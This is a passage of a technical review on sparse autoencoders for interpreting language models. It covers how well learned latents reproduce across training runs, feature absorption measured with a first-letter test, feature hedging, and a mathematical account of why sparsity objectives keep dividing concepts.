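Most of these studies count two features as a match when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since by a rough calculation the best of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would reach only about 0.15. But two directions that just pass the threshold are far from identical, because only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. A stricter threshold produced fewer matches for every design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, but it did not change the ranking of the designs.

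### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched latents between runs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30 percent were shared.

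Even with nine runs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42 percent chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1 percent would have no counterpart in the other eight. So some latents must be much more reproducible than others.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with about 87 percent accuracy which texts activated it. The latent assigned to it in another run responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs had better explanations.

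Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more to be active at once, and rose when they trained longer. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. These effects help explain why Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94 percent of latents in GPT-2, since they used the ReLU design and a much smaller dictionary. In the conference version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss, and suggest that TopK's abrupt cutoff may worsen it.

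An earlier result from Bricken and colleagues seems more encouraging. They trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, then trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on each. They matched each latent in the first dictionary to the latent in the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two networks' neurons in the same way.

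This does not conflict with the 42 percent, which is a share of latents, because 0.72 is the median best match. A cutoff at 0.72 would count only half of the latents as found again. Bricken and colleagues also let latents share a counterpart. They used a smaller dictionary and an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that both go with higher agreement. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the poor matches might come from different splits or from real differences between the two networks. Paulo and Belrose used the same network each time, which ruled out real differences between networks in their experiment.

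Dictionaries can therefore pick up structure that networks share without giving a unique list of features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that most features were similar even between a transformer and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture.

### Attempts to make runs agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. Their TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents, scored 0.80. This score is the average cosine similarity of latents paired one to one, so it does not mean that 80 percent of latents reappeared when training was repeated. The score would also be 0.80 if 60 percent of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave each design its highest score.

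They found that common latents are much more reproducible, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most common group and 0.51 for the rarest. More similar pairs also tended to be closer in meaning. A language model rated how alike the explanations of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

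Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility latent by latent, using 96 runs on the residual stream of GPT-2, again with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. They then compared several designs:

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
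|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable design has the worst reconstruction, but the trade-off is not strict. With 93 active latents, JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK does with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found TopK more consistent than ReLU. This may be partly because their ReLU dictionaries had many latents that seldom fired, which lowered the average consistency.

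Allowing more active latents made TopK less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a larger drop, from about 64 percent of latents stable at 64 active latents per token to almost none at 256. Peng and colleagues' results on embedding models suggested loosening the limit on active latents to reduce splitting, but this may also make runs agree less. Nobody has tested both effects on the same network, so it is unclear whether one setting could avoid both problems.

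In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens. But unstable latents matter little individually. Removing four times as many of them as stable ones, to allow for how rarely they fire, still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers also built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

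Another approach is to constrain training. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, force each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of exactly one. On Gemma 2 2B, this made features more consistent across runs and improved reconstruction. They warn that the reported stability of another design, the archetypal autoencoder, came from giving every run the same starting point. Gemma Scope carries a similar risk, because Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed.

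The main weakness of consistency as a goal is that a dictionary can be consistent without describing the network well. A procedure that always starts from the same weights and sees the same data will return the same dictionary every time, accurate or not. Still, as Nelson and colleagues point out, a method whose runs disagree cannot be reliably recovering the true features. Agreement between runs is therefore necessary but not sufficient for finding canonical units.

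### Agreement that comes from the method

Training runs may also find the same features because they share the same assumptions. A ReLU latent fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that it can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If a network represents small, medium and large quantities at increasing distances along one direction, no single flat boundary separates "medium" from both of the others, so no ReLU latent can fire for it alone.

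JumpReLU has the same limitation. In TopK, latents compete to be active, which allows more flexible boundaries. But every input gets the same number of active latents, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions, and some probably occupy more than others. In experiments on artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that each design missed concepts that violated its assumptions. A new design, SpaDE, allows for both curved boundaries and concepts that occupy different numbers of dimensions, and it recovered some concepts that the others had missed. Training one design repeatedly would not reveal such gaps, because every run would miss the same concepts.

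Latents can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting networks. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to judge which highlighted tokens activated that latent. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in larger models. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

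A likely reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of this structure, so a latent can respond to a single word without the network having learned anything. In the random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had found something similar in a one-layer model with shuffled weights, where many latents fired on a single token and the others were hard to interpret. A good explanation of a latent is therefore weak evidence that it reflects something the network learned.

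Repeated training distinguishes a trained network from a randomised one better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomised GPT-2, the share of stable latents, meaning those that recur across training runs, was far smaller than for the trained model, even though latents could still receive high explanation scores. The stable latents in the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend partly on what the model learned.

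### What disagreement between runs can mean

Each run may find a different sample from a single large set of features. Song and colleagues simulated this with 800 true features and 80 latents. The latents had an average similarity of 0.75 to the true features but 0.60 to the latents of another run. Sampling would also explain why rare latents are less reproducible, and why a sensible latent for Supreme Court citations can be missing from another run. If this were the whole explanation, a canonical list could exist, and combining many runs would gradually fill it in.

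If each dictionary contains part of the same list of features, we might expect larger dictionaries to agree more, because each would contain more of the list. Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. This doesn't rule out a shared list, since the extra latents may go to rare features, where there are more candidates to choose from. But runs can disagree even when there are more latents than features. When Song and colleagues used 160 latents for 80 true features, the similarity to the true features was 0.95 but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because each run used the spare latents differently.

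Alternatively, training runs may divide the same continuum at different points. Suppose a network represents years along a curve. One dictionary might have latents near 1900, 1920 and 1940, and another near 1910, 1930 and 1950. Both could describe the curve equally well without sharing any latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes such landmarks along a curve from a fixed group of directions that together span the space containing it. In either case, the curve could be a real part of the network's representation, but no particular set of points on it would be canonical.

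Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of ambiguity. In an artificial test, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane, but a typical latent in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 features reappeared in almost every run. In GPT-2, unstable latents from different runs also occupied much the same subspace, but its effective size was roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so this result is far looser than recovering a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable latents may not arise in this way.

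Some of the disagreement between runs is probably noise. Brzozowski and Chung found that many latents have encoder and decoder directions almost at right angles to each other, and that these latents tend to be harder to interpret and less likely to reappear. But discarding every unstable latent could remove useful ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their dictionary of recurring latents further, some of its directions shifted towards ones that recur less often, which suggests that the less recurrent directions help with reconstruction.

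Statisticians would ask whether the problem is identifiable, meaning whether the available evidence singles out one answer. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this into a general proposal. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and to state three things in advance: which questions about the network it should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The error of an explanation e is then

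L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The problem is identifiable if only one permitted explanation minimises L, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the latents. More data or better training can reduce estimation error, but neither helps when several explanations fit equally well. The 8 percent of latents that remained unstable after 10 billion tokens could reflect either problem, since training may also settle in local optima that are not equally good.

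To make a problem identifiable, researchers can restrict the permitted explanations or ask more questions, especially about the effects of intervening on the network. *The Dead Salmons* notes that identifiability matters even to someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm, because the evidence must still single out that algorithm. If the evidence cannot do this, researchers should report the whole set of equally good explanations instead of just one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends presenting latents as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting how stable they are across seeds. In the years example, this would mean describing the curve rather than claiming that the network has a concept of 1920 but not of 1910.

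## Feature absorption measured against known labels

Retraining shows whether a latent is reproducible, but not whether it fires on all the inputs it should. Suppose a latent fires on "sand", "sister" and "Sunday" but not on "short". It could be a broad latent for words that start with S that misses some of them, or a narrow latent for something that only the first three words share. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly, which will never include "short". To tell the two cases apart, they need to know every input that has the property, including those on which the latent doesn't fire.

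Labels this complete are rare. Bricken and colleagues could spot the gap in their Arabic latent because a computer can recognise Arabic script, but nobody has a full list of the sentences in a large body of text that involve deception, for example. Researchers can get complete labels by generating artificial activations from known features, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does with hierarchies in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. They can also pick a property of real text that a program can check.

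### The first-letter test

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a word's first letter as the known label. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, such as "dog", for which the correct answer was "D". The model is good at this task, so its activations must contain information about the first letter. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the new word.

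As a reference, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 percent of the words and tested it on the rest. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether an input has some property. The weights form a direction in activation space, which can be compared with the directions of latents. Because a probe learns from labels, which an autoencoder doesn't have, it indicates how well a single direction can do when the target is known.

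They then looked for the same information in the Gemma Scope residual-stream autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and in autoencoders they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents stood out.

Two numbers describe how well such a latent tracks its letter. Precision is the share of words activating it that start with the letter, and recall is the share of words starting with the letter that activate it. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is high only if both are high. No Gemma Scope autoencoder matched the probes. When few latents were active per token (a low L0), the letter latents had high precision but low recall, and when many were active, they had high recall but low precision. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25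 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so no single L0 was best for every letter. Latents from smaller dictionaries tended to score higher than latents from larger ones.

### Where the S in "short" went

Chanin and colleagues found a more specific cause of low recall than noisy latents by examining one autoencoder from layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 detects words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. However, it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

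The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth that of the main latent, 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 would have.

To find out whether the model relies on this contribution, the researchers ablated each latent in turn by setting its activation to zero, then measured how far the model's score for "S" fell relative to its average score for the other letters. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in so that any change came from the ablation alone. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect.

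This shows that the model uses latent 1085, but it could have been using the latent for the word's meaning rather than its spelling. The researchers therefore removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the ablation with what was left. The large effect disappeared, so the model's answer depends on the S component of latent 1085.

Chanin and colleagues use the term feature absorption for cases where a latent that appears to track a general property fails to fire on some examples of it, and a more specific latent supplies the general property's direction there. Reconstructing the activation for a word such as "short" then takes one active latent instead of two, and they prove that this lowers the training loss in a simple hierarchy.

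One probe direction identifies "short" along with the other S words, and the model uses that direction when it answers. This suggests that the network represents "starts with S" on this word much as it does elsewhere, and that the exception is in the autoencoder's dictionary rather than in the network.

### Absorption and splitting

A broad latent can also be missing because it has split into narrower ones. In one layer 0 autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lower-case L and another for words starting with a capital L. A classifier that used both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than one that used only the better of the two, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, a single latent did about as well as several.

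The difference is easiest to see from which latent supplies the first letter of each word. In this simplified example, a small dictionary starts with one S latent:

| Word | Small dictionary | After splitting | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | S | lower-case s | S |
| Sunday | S | capital S | S |
| short | S | lower-case s | "short" |

Absorption is more misleading than splitting for someone who wants to use a latent as a detector. Splitting replaces the broad latent with latents that follow an easily stated rule and together cover every case. After absorption, the broad latent is still there and its strongest examples still look like a random selection of S words, so a reader can't tell from them that "short" is an exception, or which other words might be.

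Some of the splitting described earlier looks like absorption by this definition. For example, the general "a" latent that Peng and colleagues followed was still present at 2,048 latents, but it missed most inputs whose longer prefix had its own latent. The terminology is not settled, however, and *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse, a shared parent direction that replaces its children.

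### How often it happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues had to avoid counting ordinary splits. They first collected all the main latents for a letter, adding one at a time for as long as each raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent. Such a word counts as absorbed if ablation picks out one other latent as clearly the most important, with an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's, and if that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The rate is

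absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, and say that a fairly wide range of values would also work. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including the TopK ones. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and varied widely between letters.

The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first-letter information to the position where it will answer, so removing it from the original word's position no longer has much effect.

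Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the test on 36 autoencoders for a Gemma model. In place of ablation, they required the absorbing latent to supply at least 40 percent of the activation's extent along the probe direction. Five of their autoencoders show the pattern:

| Design | Latents | L0 | Precision | F1 | Absorbed |
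|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4,000 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 4% |
| TopK | 65,000 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 41% |
| TopK | 65,000 | 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 3% |
| TopK | 65,000 | 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0% |
| ReLU | 65,000 | 187 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 12% |

At the same L0, the larger TopK dictionary has ten times as much absorption as the smaller one. Allowing more active latents almost removes absorption, but only by making the letter latents less selective. At an L0 of 640, the main latent for a typical letter fires on at least half of the words for each of about nine letters. A poor dictionary can therefore have a low absorption rate. The sparsest ReLU autoencoders also have little absorption, because they have no good letter latents.

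The same experiments show that absorption in a TopK autoencoder can occur even when the letter latent's encoder responds to the letter. With 20 active latents per token, the encoder still gave the letter latent a positive value on 85 to 96 percent of the words where only a narrower latent fired, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. The letter latent did not fire on those words because its value was not among the 20 largest. This is further evidence that the letter was present in the network's activations and the autoencoder left it out.

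### Hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption may get worse as dictionaries grow, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that small dictionaries have a different fault, which it calls feature hedging. When a dictionary doesn't have room for a separate latent for each of two correlated features, the latent for one also picks up part of the other.

It already happens with a single latent. Take two features with directions of length one at right angles, a parent and a child, where the child occurs only together with the parent. In one of the paper's examples, the parent occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and both occur on 10 percent. A latent that points exactly along the parent's direction rebuilds the parent perfectly and misses the child entirely, so the expected squared error is 0.1. If the latent instead tilts towards the child by an angle θ, and uses the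 same direction for encoding and decoding, the expected error is

E(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error from describing the parent slightly wrongly when it occurs alone, and the second is the error when both occur. The total error is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07. A blended latent therefore gives a lower reconstruction loss than a pure parent latent, which was also available. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the blended latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one.

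Hedging can occur between features that are correlated but have no hierarchy. If two features tend to occur apart, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. In these experiments, adding a second latent let the autoencoder recover both features when they were merely correlated, but adding one for a parent and child leads to absorption.

Once the child has its own latent, the parent's decoder direction no longer has to include any of the child. But an input with both features would now activate two latents, and the sparsity objective favours activating only one. The parent latent's encoder therefore gains a negative component along the child's direction, which switches the latent off when the child is present. In the narrower dictionary, where hedging mixed some of the child into the parent latent, this component was positive.

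A real dictionary probably has both absorption and hedging. Larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts, so a dictionary of any given size has latents for some child concepts but not others. A child concept can cause absorption if it has its own latent, or hedging if it doesn't.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it. They also continued training an unextended copy on the same data. If the old latents had contained parts of the new concepts, their decoder directions should shift once those concepts had their own latents. They measured how much of the shift lay in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the figure for random directions. They used the decoder because absorption mainly changes the parent latent's encoder. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far greater in dictionaries of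 4,096 latents or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

The small values at the largest sizes are weaker evidence than the trend, because random directions may be too low a baseline. Any further training probably shifts latents mostly along directions in which the activations vary, and new latents also lie along such directions. One shift, however, made clear sense. When the researchers added a single latent, it came to represent links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction represented "rel", the HTML attribute used in those links.

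### Hard and soft absorption in image models

The artificial experiments in *A is for Absorption* also produced partial absorption, in which the parent latent fires but too weakly. This happened when the parent feature's strength varied from one input to the next. The child latent adds both features in a fixed ratio, so it can't reproduce that variation, and the parent latent makes up the difference. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and didn't fire when the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75.

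Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for hard and soft absorption in image models. In hard absorption, the parent latent does not fire when the child latent does. In soft absorption, both fire, but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The researchers trained six autoencoder designs, each with about 6,100 latents, on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B.

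They had no labels for the latents, so they inferred the hierarchies from the activations for five of the six designs. The sixth has a hierarchy built in. They treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active in at least 90 percent of the cases where the other was, with stronger activations counting for more. For example, a latent for tennis could be the parent of one for tennis rackets. To detect soft absorption, they checked how often the parent was at least as active as the child when both fired, and whether the parent's activation rose or fell with that of its strongest child.

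The standard TopK design did poorly on both checks. Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but were still prone to soft absorption. On average, parents and children rose and fell together in every design, but each design also had many groups in which the parent weakened as its children strengthened. The pattern was similar for all three image models, which suggests that it comes from the training method rather than the representations.

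This evidence is less direct than the first-letter test. The 90 percent rule excludes any pair in which the parent is often inactive, so the study can't show how common severe hard absorption is. The study also has no independent measure of how strongly the image model represents the parent concept. Grandien and colleagues note that, for a picture of an egg, a model may reasonably represent "egg" more strongly than "chicken". Weak parent activation alongside strong child activation could then accurately reflect the network. The probe in the first-letter test can rule out this explanation.

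### The choice of labels

Later studies, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), reuse the first-letter task to judge new designs. Absorption rates measured on spelling may not carry over to concepts such as dishonesty, because a word's first letter never depends on context and has little to do with the word's meaning. Many dictionaries also have latents for individual words, each of which could absorb a letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the benchmark to families of concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a related problem with concepts based on meaning. In 60 percent of cases, the latent that best covered a list such as weekdays did not fire mainly on inputs that activated the latent for a wider group such as time. The figure was 13 percent for random subsets of the wider group.

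The letter latents also represent letters only approximately. The latent chosen for a letter closely matched the set of words starting with that letter in only 5 percent of cases. More often, it fired on nearly all of those words and on others too, for a total 2.7 times as large. The extra words tended to have the letter near the start. For example, the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

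An absorbing latent can represent a concept that only partly overlaps with the one it absorbs. In one dictionary, the S latent missed 682 test words that start with S. Other latents absorbed 486 of them, and a single latent accounted for 306 of those. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a word, including "isStatic" and "RestController", so only 56 percent of the words that activate it start with S. Its concept is more specific than "starts with S" but isn't a special case of it, as "short" is, and the latent replaces the S latent where the two concepts overlap.

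Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorbing latents are not children of the latents they replace. Part of their evidence is that none of 7,067 absorbing latents fired mainly where its parent did, but this result is nearly guaranteed because absorbing latents are by definition active where the parent is silent. A more informative result is that, in the dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the words activating these latents did not start with the letter.

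Across all 36 autoencoders, absorption explained only 19 percent of the words that a letter's latent missed. Many of the others were not English. For instance, the latent for B missed Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-". The probe also did poorly on words of this kind, so the latent probably missed them because the network itself represents their first letter only weakly.

A miss is also an error only relative to a concept that someone chose. Researchers can train a probe for any property they can label, and a successful probe shows that the information is available, not that the network treats the property as a unit. If the network's own concept is closer to "S near the start", then part of the mismatch is between that concept and the human label. The ablation of "short" is the best evidence against this objection, because it shows that the model uses the probe's direction to produce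 its answer. But the prompt asked for the first letter, so the experiment cannot show whether the network would use the same concept when it isn't asked to spell.

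## Why a sparsity objective keeps dividing concepts

In the first-letter test, Gemma's activations encoded that "short" starts with S, but the S latent did not activate. The training loss explains why latents miss cases like this and why larger dictionaries keep producing narrower latents. Small examples with known features show how, because we can calculate the loss of each possible dictionary by hand.

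### Two explanations of splitting

Bricken and colleagues consider the narrowest latents the closest to the network's real features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, credits Demian Till with a rival account from 2024. On this account, an autoencoder with enough latents encodes combinations of features instead of the features themselves. A latent for "the" in abstract algebra would then combine the word "the" with the topic of algebra, which the network represents separately.

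Under both accounts, the many latents for "the" should have similar decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues would say this is because the underlying features have similar effects on the output, while Till would say it is because the latents share an ingredient. The clusters of similar latents in large dictionaries are therefore not evidence for one account over the other.

Till's argument depends on frequency. Suppose a network has two common features, A and B, which often occur together, and a rare feature, C. A dictionary with three latents could have one for each feature, or it could have latents for A alone, B alone and "A and B", and ignore C. The compound latent lowers the penalty whenever A and B occur together, but ignoring C causes an error whenever C occurs. If the three directions have length one and are at right angles, the compound latent reduces L1 by about 0.59 each time,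 as the next example shows. With λ = 0.1, this lowers the loss by 0.059. Ignoring C raises it by 0.9 each time C occurs, because a squared error of 1 replaces a penalty of 0.1. The dictionary without C therefore has the lower loss if A and B occur together more than about 15 times as often as C occurs.

That dictionary lacks a real feature, C, and has a latent that is easy to interpret but isn't a feature. Added latents can represent C, but they can also represent other common combinations, including A and B in different proportions, so a dictionary can grow much larger and still lack latents for the rarest features.

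### Blue squares

Take a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, each of length one and all at right angles. Every input has one colour and one shape, so the activation vector for a blue square is

x = blue + square

and its length is √2, by Pythagoras. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the autoencoder's offset be zero and its reconstruction perfect, so that dictionaries differ only in their penalty.

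If each input combines one of three colours with one of three shapes, a dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape has six latents. Two are active on every input, each at strength 1, so L0 = 2 and L1 = 2. A dictionary with one latent per combination has nine, of which one is active on each input. The latent for blue squares, for example, has the unit-length decoder direction (blue + square)/√2 and fires at strength √2. The reconstruction is the same, but L0 falls to 1 and L1 falls by 29 percent, to √2 (about 1.41).

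A ReLU encoder can produce this code. The latent for blue squares computes

z = ReLU(√2(blue·x + square·x) − √2)

where blue·x measures how far x extends along the blue direction. For a blue square, the two measurements add up to 2 and the latent fires at √2. For an input with only one of the two properties they add up to 1, which the threshold cancels exactly.

Between the two dictionaries, the blue latent would appear to split into three narrower ones, for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. The square latent would appear to split too, and each narrow latent would descend from two broad ones. That could be why the technical-writing latents that Bricken and colleagues linked across dictionary sizes did not form a tree.

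The saving in L1 grows with the number of properties. If four properties each take ten values, a dictionary with a separate latent for each value needs 40 latents and gives an L1 of 4. Using one compound latent for each combination of values lowers the L1 to 2 but requires 10,000 latents. A larger dictionary has room for more of these compounds, starting with the most common.

Compounds can fail on combinations missing from the training data, and the training loss doesn't measure this. If the training data contained no blue triangles, the six separate latents could still reconstruct one, but the eight compounds could not. Every compound that supplies blue also supplies a square or a circle, which can't be subtracted because activations can't be negative.

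TopK dictionaries have no L1 penalty, but the cap on active latents has a similar effect. If only one latent can be active per input, the dictionary needs all nine compound latents to reconstruct every vector perfectly. The six separate latents are enough once two can be active. Peng and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their general latent for the prefix "a" stopped disappearing when they allowed more latents to be active.

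### Labradors and dogs

Compounds of colour and shape require extra latents, but when one concept implies another, the penalty can fall without adding any. Suppose a network represents most dogs with the direction "dog", and labradors with "dog" plus a second direction for what is specific to labradors. The two directions are at right angles and each has length one. A dictionary with one latent for each direction has an L1 of 2 on every labrador.

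Now change the decoder direction of the labrador latent to (dog + labrador)/√2, and let the encoder compute

dog latent = ReLU(dog·x − labrador·x)

labrador latent = ReLU(√2 labrador·x)

| Input | Activation vector | Dog latent | Labrador latent | L1 now | L1 before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog | dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Labrador | dog + labrador | 0 | √2 | √2 | 2 |

The network has not changed, the reconstruction is still perfect, and there are still two latents, but the dog latent no longer fires on labradors, an effect known as feature absorption.

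The dog latent now fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". If a larger dictionary had a latent for every breed, and every dog in the data belonged to one of those breeds, the dog latent would never fire and the absorption would look like an ordinary split.

### One latent for every input

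These savings have a limit, which follows from the triangle inequality: the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. If a dictionary rebuilds x perfectly from decoder directions of length one, then

‖x‖ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ = L1

with equality only if every active latent points in the same direction as x. The lowest possible L1 for an input is therefore the length of its activation vector. To reach that minimum on every input, a dictionary needs a latent for every direction in which some activation vector points. One active latent is then enough, so L0 is as low as possible too.

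The nine compounds already reach the minimum penalty, since every vector in that example has length √2. But if the blue varied from pale to vivid while the square stayed the same, the vectors would point in a continuous range of directions. Adding latents would then keep lowering the penalty, even though the network would still have only six features.

Dorrell extends this result to imperfect reconstruction with a learned offset. In a sufficiently wide dictionary, the optimal solution divides the data into rays (half-lines starting at the offset) and gives each ray its own latent, so weak and strong versions of the same input share a latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, only four latents became active, one for each arm. A dictionary can therefore stop dividing the data early, but only if the data lie on a few rays.

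The strength of the penalty also affects when concepts stop dividing. By Dorrell's calculation, a new latent can lower the loss of an optimised dictionary only if some input has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2, in the notation used here. The L1 penalty shrinks each active latent by λ/2, so one active latent leaves an error of exactly λ/2, and two at right angles leave a larger error of √2 × λ/2. By this test, adding compounds can always improve the dictionary of six separate latents for colours and shapes, but no new latent can improve the dictionary of nine compounds. The stopping point depends on λ and the directions in the data, not on the number of features in the network.

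Real dictionaries are far from this limit, because they have many fewer latents than their training data has tokens. Dorrell also lets the activations take whatever values best suit each input, while a ReLU encoder has less freedom because a flat boundary often can't separate one vector from many others. So the limit shows which way the loss pushes as dictionaries grow, but how far a given dictionary has moved in that direction has to be measured.

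### Which latents can coexist

A dictionary of realistic size can at best reach a local optimum, where no small change lowers the loss. Dorrell derives conditions that every local optimum must satisfy. The main one concerns the inputs on which a given latent d is inactive. Each of these inputs defines a point whose coordinates are how strongly each other latent fires, relative to its own average. The convex hull of these points is the region that a rubber sheet stretched around them would enclose. The angles between d's decoder direction and the other decoder directions define one more point, which must lie inside the hull.

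For two latents, d and j, that are sometimes off together, the condition becomes

1 − cos θ ≤ (strongest activation of j while d is off) / (average activation of j)

where θ is the angle between their decoder directions. Let d be a latent for all dogs and j a latent for labradors. The labrador latent never fires while the dog latent is off, so the right-hand side is zero. The condition then holds only if cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. A dictionary with both latents can therefore always lower its loss by changing them.

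After absorption, the labrador latent fires at full strength while the dog latent is off. If labradors appear in one input in 100, always at the same strength, the right-hand side is 100. The left-hand side is at most 2, so the pair is stable.

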